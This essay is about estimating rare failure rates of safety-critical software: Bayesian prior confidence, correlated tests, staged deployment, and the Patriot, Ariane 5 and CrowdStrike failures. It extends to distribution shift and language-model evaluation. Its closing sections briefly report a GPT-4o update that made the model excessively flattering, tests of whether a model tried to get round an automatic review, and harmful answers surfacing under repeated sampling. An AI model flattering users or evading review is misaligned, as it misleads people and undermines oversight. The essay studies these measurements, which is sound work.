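No one can claim that a car will never be involved in a fatal accident, since a tyre may burst on a motorway. In their study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced freedom from faults with an engineering goal. They supposed that a company aims for a fatality rate one hundredth of that of human drivers, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and has prior confidence θ that it has met this goal. They also set a lowest possible rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for catastrophic hardware failures.

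The company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Here p is the human fatality rate per mile, ε is the lower rate the company has set as its goal, and θ is the prior probability that the cars meet that goal. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal have a rate of exactly ε, and cars that miss it have a rate just above p. The odds that the cars meet the goal start at θ/(1 − θ), and each mile without a fatality multiplies them by e^(p−ε). For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the company needs [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))]/(p − ε) miles without a fatality.

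With 90% prior confidence, this comes to 69 million miles instead of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and their hundred cars would take a little over three years rather than 12.5. With 50% prior confidence, the requirement is about 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical figure. With 10%, it rises to 476 million. In this example, prior confidence therefore reduces the driving required only if the company starts out thinking that its cars are more likely than not to be a hundred times safer than human drivers.

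The mileage is manageable for less demanding claims. A robot that inspects offshore rigs might have a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the robot meets the goal, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles instead of 3,000.

No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the company has not said how far below the goal its cars might be, and in the worst case they are exactly at it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a 2026 paper on vehicles that move to new conditions, gives an example of a similar limit. Confidence there levels off near 90%, and the prior beliefs largely determine that level.

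*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, explains where the prior confidence might come from. Cars have relatively simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers may be able to build without machine learning and verify conventionally. Bishop and colleagues are more cautious, because hazards on the road can be hard to detect and nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without considering the particular car it monitors.

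### Why one failure costs so much

In a classical test, a single failure raises the number of demands required from about 3/p to 4.7/p. If the argument instead depends on the system being fault-free, a single failure invalidates it, because the probability of being fault-free drops to zero and the assessor has no other belief to rely on. The assessor must then allow for a worst case in which the system fails on nearly every demand.

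Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage, though some people may find it too fragile. They argue that this is how people treat a critical product that was supposed to be practically free of design faults. After a suspicious failure, the operator takes the product out of service to repair the fault, shows that the design was not to blame, or shows that the fault rarely causes a failure. The last option is a new argument and needs its own evidence.

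For the cars, the assessor never claimed that a fatality was impossible, so one fatality does not defeat the argument, but it greatly increases the driving required. With 90% prior confidence, one fatality raises the distance required under the theorem of Zhao and colleagues from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, which is 22 times as far. The classical distance rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The Bayesian increase is so much larger because the fatality changes the worst case. Most of the confidence had come from the possibility that the car was very safe, with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ fatal accidents per mile, and a fatality is strong evidence against that possibility because such a car would almost never have one.

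In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method to predictions made after failures. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and gives a prior belief for each. Salako and Muhammad then derived the lowest chance that the software will handle the next m demands, given any number of past successes and failures.

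In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46 demands. With a fully specified uniform prior, this requires 4,602 demands with no failures or 9,229 with one. If the assessor keeps only part of that prior, as beliefs about three intervals, the worst case requires about 40,000 demands with no failures. With one failure, it requires between 52,000 and 63,000, depending on where the intervals lie. Each further failure adds roughly 23,000 or 24,000 demands. The smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which the assessor may have had no evidence, therefore reduced the required testing by tens of thousands of demands.

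After a failure, some priors limit how much confidence any number of later successes can build. In the worst case, the possibility that the software is fault-free no longer adds to confidence, so the limit depends on the assessor's other beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the software is fault-free, 99% sure that it fails on at most one demand in a million, and 99.9% sure that it fails on at most one in 100,000. After a failure, the guaranteed chance of handling the next 10,000 demands without failure can never exceed 90.5%. If the assessor is instead 99.9% sure only that the software fails on at most one demand in 1,000, the ceiling falls to 0.0045%. If the assessor states only the probability that the software is fault-free, the ceiling is zero.

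Salako and Muhammad also recall a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright about repairs. Starting again from zero after a repair is less cautious than it seems, because it discards the failure as well as the successes. In the uniform example, the team then needs 4,602 new demands, however early the failure came. If it instead counts the failure and assumes that the repair changed nothing, it needs 9,229 in total.

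### When one test affects the next

The calculations above treat each demand as an independent trial. In practice, a fault may corrupt the system's memory and cause a series of failures, or a car may enter a storm and make one mistake after another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals the ordinary failure probability x, and failures come in clusters if λ is higher.

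A bad system is more likely to pass testing if its failures cluster. A system that fails on one demand in 100 has about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 independent tests. With the same overall failure rate, but a 90% chance that each failure is followed by another, the chance of passing is 36%. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that an assessor who starts without enough confidence may gain confidence from successful tests at first and then lose it as the successes continue.

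An invented example shows how this can happen. A team needs brakes that fail no more than once in 1,000 presses. It gives a 60% chance that the brakes are good, with each press having an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and a 30% chance that they are bad, with an independent 1 in 100 chance per press. The remaining 10% is for bad brakes whose failures are not independent. In any run of tests, these have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on every press, and otherwise they do not fail at all.

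After 1,000 good presses, the team has practically ruled out the brakes that fail independently once in 100 presses, and its confidence that the brakes are good has risen from 60% to 85%. But even good brakes should fail about once in 10,000 presses, while the all-or-nothing brakes have a 99% chance of showing no failures, however long the run. A much longer run without failures therefore lowers the team's confidence, to 69% after 10,000 presses and 23% after 30,000.

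With exactly one failure in the 10,000 presses, the team could have ruled out the all-or-nothing brakes and been almost certain that the brakes were good. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a system with some failures deserves more confidence than one with none. If the team's initial 60% confidence had been that the brakes were fault-free, it would have risen to about 86% and stayed there, because fault-free brakes always pass.

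The example is extreme, and a team could deal with it by restarting the system between tests. Salako and Zhao also found situations in which assuming independence is still conservative. They advise assessors to work out how much prior confidence is necessary before paying for the tests, since the tests may be futile without it.

### Deploying in stages

An aircraft type may fly for 10⁹ hours in total, but not in its first year. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed confidence bootstrapping, in which certification at first requires confidence only for the small fleet and short period immediately ahead. In the paper's outline, flight tests support confidence in the first six months of operation, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

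In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, all copies of a new system together run for 10⁵ hours in their first year. With 95% prior confidence, a test of 10⁴ hours, which is feasible, is enough to support a prediction over ten times as many hours. If the first year passes without failure, the record is 1.1 × 10⁵ hours. This record supports a prediction of about 10⁶ hours without failure in the following year, again with a chance of at least 96%. Three more tenfold steps bring the fleet to 10⁹ hours.

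Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet may grow under such a scheme. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that the record supports. With a prior of about 92%, a record without mishaps gives 95% confidence in five times as much further operation. If the fleet stays the same size, one year without mishaps supports the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times the past amount (the original operation plus five times as much) in only √6, or about 2.45, times as long. One year without mishaps then supports less than a year and a half of further operation.

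A sudden expansion can quickly shorten the horizon. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts its horizon to about ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year of production and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15 months. A regulator could set a minimum horizon and limit production to stay above it.

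Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that cars on public roads are free of faults. They suggest using the method only for a short trial, in which a very low accident rate has almost the same effect as a rate of zero. If a company is 80% sure that its cars have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants to be 90% confident that a trial will have no accidents, it may plan a trial of three times the distance already driven. It could run one car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after.

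Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that bootstrapping puts more risk on early users. Bloomfield and Rushby's example supports this objection. After the 10⁴-hour test, the chance of a failure in the first 10⁵ hours may be as high as 3.6%, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on average. For the next 10⁶ hours, the upper limit on the hourly rate is about a tenth of that. If the failure is a fatal crash and the system drives a car at 30 miles per hour, the first rate is slightly higher than the death rate with human drivers.

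Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users face more risk but consider the practice ethically sound, because the estimated risk is low enough at every stage. They appeal to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The initial risk must be tolerable, and good experience then lowers the estimate. They also say that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. In his seminar abstract, *SCSC Talk* (2022), however, Koopman says that both phased deployments and arguments from "probably perfect" software expose road users to undue risk. He proposes that companies bootstrap on the safety case instead of on vehicle tests.

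The reply works if the first-stage risk is tolerable, but that is a judgment about acceptable harm, which the theorem does not settle. The reply is also easier to defend for people who chose to buy the car than for pedestrians, who did not. Nearly all of the protection comes from the 95% prior, which guarantees at least a 95% chance that no failure ever occurs in any of the stages. If the system belongs to the other 5%, its users or people near them will discover this.

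### What justifies the number q

The 95% in Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an illustration rather than a measurement. Engineers have been badly wrong in their confidence in systems before. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. Teams had verified both of these expensive systems before putting them into operation.

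Strigini and Povyakalo suggest the record of earlier products as one of two ways to support a value for q. If an organisation has built similar systems by the same process and they all proved fault-free, the next one probably will be too. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has succeeded in all n of its uses, justifying a q of 95% takes 18 such products. It also takes an argument that the new product is not an exception.

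The other way is to estimate how many faults a program has before verification and what share verification catches. If a program typically has two faults and verification catches each with 99% probability, the chance that none remains is about 98%. But this estimate requires knowing how many faults earlier programs contained, including any that nobody found.

Both arguments have the same difficulty. An old product that has run for twenty years without a failure may still contain a fault that causes a failure once in a thousand years. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow the good possibility to be a very low failure rate instead of zero. This makes q easier to justify, but the guarantee no longer holds indefinitely. With a 95% prior and a low rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the guaranteed chance of no failure is still almost 95% over 10⁵ hours but falls to 35% over 10⁹ hours.

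Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, tried to derive the probability of perfection from the operating experience of previous similar systems. Salako and Muhammad still list how best to obtain prior beliefs from diverse evidence as an open question. They add that for extremely strict requirements, the prior will strongly influence the result even with the conservative method. To defend a figure such as 95%, a company therefore has to say how often systems it built and checked in the same way later turned out to contain a dangerous fault. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that such evidence is not widely available, and think that for now only organisations with strong internal records may have enough of it.

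## The assumption that the future will resemble the past

A test record describes only the period in which engineers collected it. Anyone who uses it to predict a later period assumes that two things will stay the same: the system's chance of failing on each kind of demand, and the operational profile, which is how often each kind occurs. If a share π₁ of demands is of one kind and the system fails on a fraction f₁ of them, and so on for the other kinds, the overall failure probability is

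p = π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + …

A change in any π or any f can change p, and a long run of successes gives no warning of it.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives the example of a self-driving car that operates in one city all year. Rain, darkness and similar conditions make 9% of its driving scenarios adverse in summer and 14% in winter. If the car fails in one adverse scenario in 1,000 and one ordinary scenario in 100,000, its failure probability per scenario is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ in summer and 14.9 × 10⁻⁵ in winter, about 50% higher. A company that completed 30,000 summer scenarios without a failure could claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per scenario. That claim would be true in summer, but the same unmodified car would exceed the limit in winter.

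The company could allow for this if it knew the mix of scenarios in each season. No kind of scenario becomes more than 14/9 times as common in winter, so the failure probability cannot rise by more than that factor, and the company could multiply the summer limit by 1.56 to cover the change. But this works only if "adverse" covers the same conditions in both seasons. If it snows in winter but never snowed during the summer test, the factor for snow is infinite and the summer record sets no limit on the winter failure probability.

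### A missile battery left running

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to a number with only 24 binary digits of precision, so the result was slightly too small. The error grew in proportion to the computer's running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. Once the radar had detected a Scud, the computer used the time to work out where to look for it next, so the error shifted the search area away from the missile. The shift was 7 metres after one hour, 55 after eight and 137 after 20, by which point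 the Scud was outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its search area was 687 metres off.

The Army had expected crews to run a Patriot for only a few hours in one place before moving it. A hundred batteries that each ran for eight hours and then restarted would have given no evidence of how the system would behave in its 21st hour. The designers had also planned for aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, but Scuds flew at about 3,750. The drift was proportional to both the target's speed and the running time.

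Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50%, where tracking fails, at 20 hours. According to GAO, officials corrected the software but did not use the data to calculate this limit, because they assumed no crew ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

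### A rocket with another rocket's software

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to navigation software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One routine in this software aligned the navigation sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, this let launch crews restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds, which they had done once, in 1989. The feature had no purpose on Ariane 5. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The backup navigation unit shut down first, and the active unit, running identical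 software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Engineers had considered this kind of failure. They found seven variables that could cause it but protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin made the other three safe. One of those three was the velocity figure, for which this reasoning held on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 they decided to use a software model instead of the real units in simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on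 Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

In the formula above, the software's f was 1 for velocities over the limit, and Ariane 4's π for those velocities was 0. Their product was 0 however many times Ariane 4 flew, so its flight record could not have revealed the fault.

### Updates, new surroundings and attackers

A software update can change the chance of failure on every kind of demand. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to computers running its software, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. The file caused the program to read a 21st input value when the surrounding code supplied only 20. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they did not use the 21st value. Bloomfield and Rushby list software updates, accumulated state, a changing environment and exposure to attack among the changes that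 any argument from past operation has to address.

A system's surroundings can also change while the system stays in the same place. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the model had begun to raise false alerts. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients.

An attacker changes the operational profile on purpose. In 2013 the developers of Log4j, a library that many programs use to keep logs, added a feature that could make it fetch and run a stranger's code if it logged a certain short string. Ordinary users had no reason to type such a string, and programs ran with this fault for eight years before a security researcher reported it in late 2021. Attackers were soon sending the string to computers all over the internet. If ordinary users would produce a dangerous input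 once in 10¹² demands, testers would need a record of trillions of failure-free demands to learn much about it. An attacker who knows the input can send it every time, so the failure probability for those demands is one. A failure rate measured in ordinary use therefore sets no limit on the rate under attack, unless something stops attackers from finding or sending the input.

### Why a longer record does not help

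In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that past experience cannot justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. Even if it always has so far, using that record as evidence about the future assumes the belief in question.

The Ariane rockets illustrate the problem. One hypothesis is that the navigation software works at any velocity, and another is that it works only below a limit that Ariane 4 never reaches. Both predict success on every Ariane 4 flight, so a hundred more flights would not change their relative odds, whatever statistical method the engineers used.

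An engineer who knows about the 16-bit integer can choose between these hypotheses without any flights. The same knowledge shows that a faster climb could cause the failure and that a new coat of paint could not. After the accident, the Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check each against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The engineer still expects computer arithmetic to work tomorrow as it does today, so this doesn't answer Hume. But people have tested that expectation in billions of computers, and it doesn't depend on which rocket carries the computer.

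A company can watch for a rise in the failure rate and react to it when failures are frequent, but this is too slow when they are rare. Suppose that a system fails once in a million demands and an unnoticed change makes it ten times worse. There is a 37% chance that the next 100,000 demands will produce no failure. The first failure would be weak evidence of a change, because even the unchanged system has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 demands. The system would have failed several times before there was clear statistical evidence of the change. Monitoring precursors, such as the drift in the Israeli Patriot data, can give earlier warning, but engineers must know what to measure.

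### What "proven in use" requires

Safety standards allow a company to rely on past operation under an argument called "proven in use". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts the argument only for a component with a restricted and clearly specified function. The company must have documentary evidence about one specific configuration and show that the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or close enough. If they differ, it must analyse and test the effect of the difference. Operating time should count only if failures during it would have been detected.

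ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, sets similar conditions on the component and its use, and adds numerical targets. For its most demanding safety level, the target is fewer than one incident in 10⁹ hours, where an incident is a reported failure that could have led to a breach of a safety goal. A company can support this with 1.2 × 10⁹ hours of service without an incident, which gives only 70% confidence. For 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 3 × 10⁹ hours. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would supply 1.2 × 10⁹ hours in three years. A maker of brake computers can collect such a record if it leaves the design unchanged for that long, but a company that retrains its driving software every month cannot.

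Under these rules, the Ariane engineers would have had to compare the two rockets' conditions of use. They would have found the fault this way only if someone had realised that horizontal velocity was a relevant condition.

The rules also leave open how much a record is worth when the conditions are similar but not the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence* observes that practitioners tend to count either the whole record or none of it. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) treats "proven in use" and the transport rule "globally at least equivalent" as the same kind of claim, which statistical methods can examine.

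### Carrying evidence across a change

Suppose a company is 95% sure that the old version of a system fails at most once in a million demands, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15%, so the company can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the same limit. Complete certainty about the old version would raise this minimum only to 90%. To justify more confidence than that, the company needs evidence from operating the new version or better reasons to believe that the change was harmless.

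Researchers have developed this idea with conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to pairs of failure rates, one before a change and one after, to cover a new version of a car or a new environment. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) addresses the case where the assessor believes the change improved the car. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) adds prior confidence that the system is fault-free, which can help when there has been little operation since the change.

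*Reusing Operational Evidence* again uses the example of the city car, this time moving from winter to summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that the car is no worse in summer than in winter, partly because summer has fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the calculated confidence that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000 is 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The paper estimates that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

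The confidence figures seem too high for a worst case. The paper omits its proof, and the assessor's stated beliefs allow the following prior:

| Prior probability | Failures in winter | Failures in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | none | just over 1 in 1,000 |

With this prior, the winter record raises confidence after the 200 summer scenarios from 82.7% to 84.7%. About 160 more summer scenarios would give the same increase, so the paper is roughly right about how many summer scenarios the winter record is equivalent to, although its guarantee is too strong.

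The last row limits what the winter record can establish. A car that fails in summer but never in winter, perhaps because its trouble with cyclists doesn't show up on low-traffic winter streets, would pass any number of winter scenarios. Under this prior, no winter record, however long, could raise confidence above 86%. To get past that limit, the assessor would need more summer driving or a reason to rule out such a car.

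*Reusing Operational Evidence* assumes that the car's software does not change and leaves software changes to future work. In principle, the same mathematics applies to an update, but the assessor would need grounds for being 90% sure that the new software is no worse than the old, and weather statistics cannot provide those grounds.

### How detailed the record must be

An assessor has to know what past conditions were to check whether they have stayed the same. A log that records only successes and failures may not contain enough information. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied how much difference one missing detail can make.

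In one example, a monitor checks each movement a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10¹⁰ decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is within a somewhat higher limit. As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log can distinguish the two types.

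Suppose the monitor reaches the required 95% confidence after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions restore that confidence. If the log also shows the type of failure, and the assessor assumes that even a good monitor makes each type at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions, about 10¹³ more are needed. At ten decisions a second, one car would take about 32,000 years of driving to make that many. If the assessor does not assume a minimum failure rate for each type, no number of correct decisions is enough.

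Knowing the type of failure makes recovery harder because a good monitor might almost never miss a danger, even if it sometimes intervenes needlessly. A miss is therefore strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the log does not show the type, this evidence is lost, because the calculation treats the failure as one of either type that a good monitor could have made. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with a coarse log can stay conservative by calculating the answer for every possible combination of types and using the worst. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and do not translate into accident rates.

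Their model assumes a stable operational profile within a narrow set of conditions, such as version 5.2 of the software at junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. It applies only between significant updates or changes in the environment. Narrower conditions make a constant failure probability more plausible but leave fewer decisions to count. In their sample figures, one set of conditions has 50,000 decisions, far short of the 10¹³ above, with two needless interventions and two misses.

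Even sorting these decisions takes work, because when the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor. Salako and Muhammad also allowed for an assessor who doubts that decisions are independent. A long enough run of successes then lowered the guaranteed confidence, as in the earlier work by Salako and Zhao, this time towards zero.

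### Distribution shift and hosted models

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine learning model receives in use and those in its training or test data, as with the sepsis model. Shift affects conventional software too, as Ariane shows, but with a learned model it is harder to tell in advance which differences matter. The Ariane engineers could have found the 16-bit limit by reading the code. A pedestrian detector has no such line of code, and its accuracy might depend on the angle of the sun, the fashion in winter coats or a new type of camera lens. To calculate the correction factor of 1.56 in the summer example, the company had to know which conditions affected the car's chance of failure. For an opaque model, the company has to guess these conditions or find them by testing.

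Many organisations now use models that run on the developer's computers. The developer can retrain such a model, change its standing instructions or add a filter without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. A business that had tested GPT-4o in March had results for a different system, though its software still requested the model by the same name.

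In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine how model updates affect users. Update opacity occurs when even expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version on the same input. A doctor who has used a diagnostic model for a year learns when its warnings are reliable and where it tends to go wrong. After an update, the doctor may keep relying on those lessons even though they describe the old version. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change, or the record may be inaccessible or too technical to use during a shift.

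Copies of what seems to be the same system can also behave differently at different sites because they learned from local data or received updates on different dates. Hatherley distinguishes these differences between sites from changes over time. Adding up hours from many copies can therefore overstate the experience with any one model. A year's use at each of a thousand hospitals amounts to a thousand years of experience with one model only if they all ran the same one.

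Regulation covers part of the problem. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical software describe in advance the changes they expect to make and how they will control them. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many updates need no new assessment under the EU rules but still alter how far users should rely on the outputs. They argue that telling users about every change would overload them, and propose instead that developers measure a system's properties over time and tell users when a change crosses a set threshold.

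Such thresholds would help only with changes large enough to measure. If an update raised the rate of dangerous diagnoses from one in a million to one in 100,000, a routine comparison on 10,000 cases would most likely find no dangerous diagnosis from either version, so the update would not cross any threshold.

### What a retrained model inherits

An update to conventional software may change twenty lines of a car's radio code without touching the braking code. If reviewers can show that the two cannot interfere with each other, the braking code's full operating record still counts as evidence. Reviewers usually cannot isolate the effects of retraining a neural network in this way, so a cautious assessor would restart its count of failure-free demands at zero, as after a repair.

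Records from the earlier model are still useful because they contain real demands with known outcomes. Let d be the probability that the new version fails on a demand that the old one handled correctly. The new version's failure probability is at most the old version's plus d. The developer can estimate d by running recorded demands through the new version. If three million of them, drawn at random, produce no such failure, d is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. If the old version's failure probability was also below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, the new version's is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ with at least 90% confidence.

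Comparing the two versions on replayed demands takes as many demands as testing the new version from scratch, but far less time and effort. The developer does not have to wait for the demands to occur, and people need to judge only the cases in which the versions give different answers. If the versions differ on one demand in a thousand, three million replayed demands leave 3,000 to examine.

Replay works well for a model that reads X-rays, because its answer does not change the next X-ray. It works less well for a car, since braking earlier changes what the camera sees afterwards, or for a chatbot, since a different reply leads to a different conversation. For these systems, the recording stops being realistic as soon as the new version behaves differently, and the developer needs to simulate or operate the new version to find out what happens next. Recorded demands also reflect the old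 operational profile, which may change if a better model attracts new users or leads existing ones to attempt harder tasks.

A developer might also point to its record with earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has always succeeded gives a 51 in 52 chance that the next update will be harmless after 50 harmless ones. That is far too low for a system whose failures could kill people. The formula also assumes that the next update is of the same kind as the others, which CrowdStrike's was not.

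## What tests of language models can estimate

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt (the text a user sends) can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. The probability of failure in real use is therefore an average over the prompts people send and the answers the model might give to each.

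Developers more often report a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers choose benchmark questions to cover a range of topics, but estimating a failure probability requires questions drawn from the operational profile. A model that scores 98% may therefore fail on more or less than 2% of demands in use. For example, a safety benchmark may consist entirely of requests that a model should refuse, though most users may never send such a request.

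Benchmarks also tend to include only one or a few trials of each question. If a model answers a question correctly three times out of three, its probability of failure on that question could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3), the exact version of the rule of three).

The judge that decides whether each answer is a failure is often another language model, and its false alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. The judge will then flag about 101 answers in every 100,000, of which only one is a failure. To measure a failure rate this low, testers need a judge with a false-alarm rate well below one in 100,000, or people who check every flagged answer.

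Some tests record no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples from developers' own evaluations. In one, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini misgraded nothing in 2,800 attempts, which supports an upper limit of about 0.1% on its misgrading rate, with 95% confidence. In another, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made no attempts to get round an automatic review (0.0% of samples). A reader would need to know the number of samples to calculate a limit from that result.

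### A rare failure among a billion users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If a particular failure affects one in a million of them each week, it affects about 1,200 people a week. If each user sends 50 requests a week, the failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per request. By the rule of three, supporting a limit that low would take 150 million failure-free requests, all properly sampled and correctly judged. The failure would almost certainly not occur in a benchmark with a few thousand questions.

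Rare failures are a bigger problem with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps on their own. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a billion users running agents continuously, among whom even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often.

### Asking the same question many times

Asking a model the same question thousands of times can reveal failures that benchmarks miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They first took one answer to each request with random sampling turned off, then drew 10,000 random answers to each and had a judge model grade them.

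| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request even if only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is not a failure rate. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would also give a perfectly safe model a figure of 63% in that column. But if the judge wrongly flags answers equally often for all five models, the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B limits the judge's false alarms to about two in 100,000 answers, too few to account for the high figures of the Llama and Qwen models.

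*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a benchmark-style score with a failure rate on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The score came from three answers per prompt and the failure rate from 100, both with randomness set to its minimum. Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and had a failure rate of 19.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and had a failure rate of 7.8%.

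The small number of answers behind the score, to which Broadwater attributes the gap, is unlikely to be the main cause. An average over three answers per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but it is not systematically more favourable. The marking scheme gives half a mark to an answer that neither clearly refuses nor does direct harm. Under this scheme, the 9,000 answers behind the failure rate would give Gemma a score of about 0.88, not 0.978, so the two measurements probably differed in some other way.

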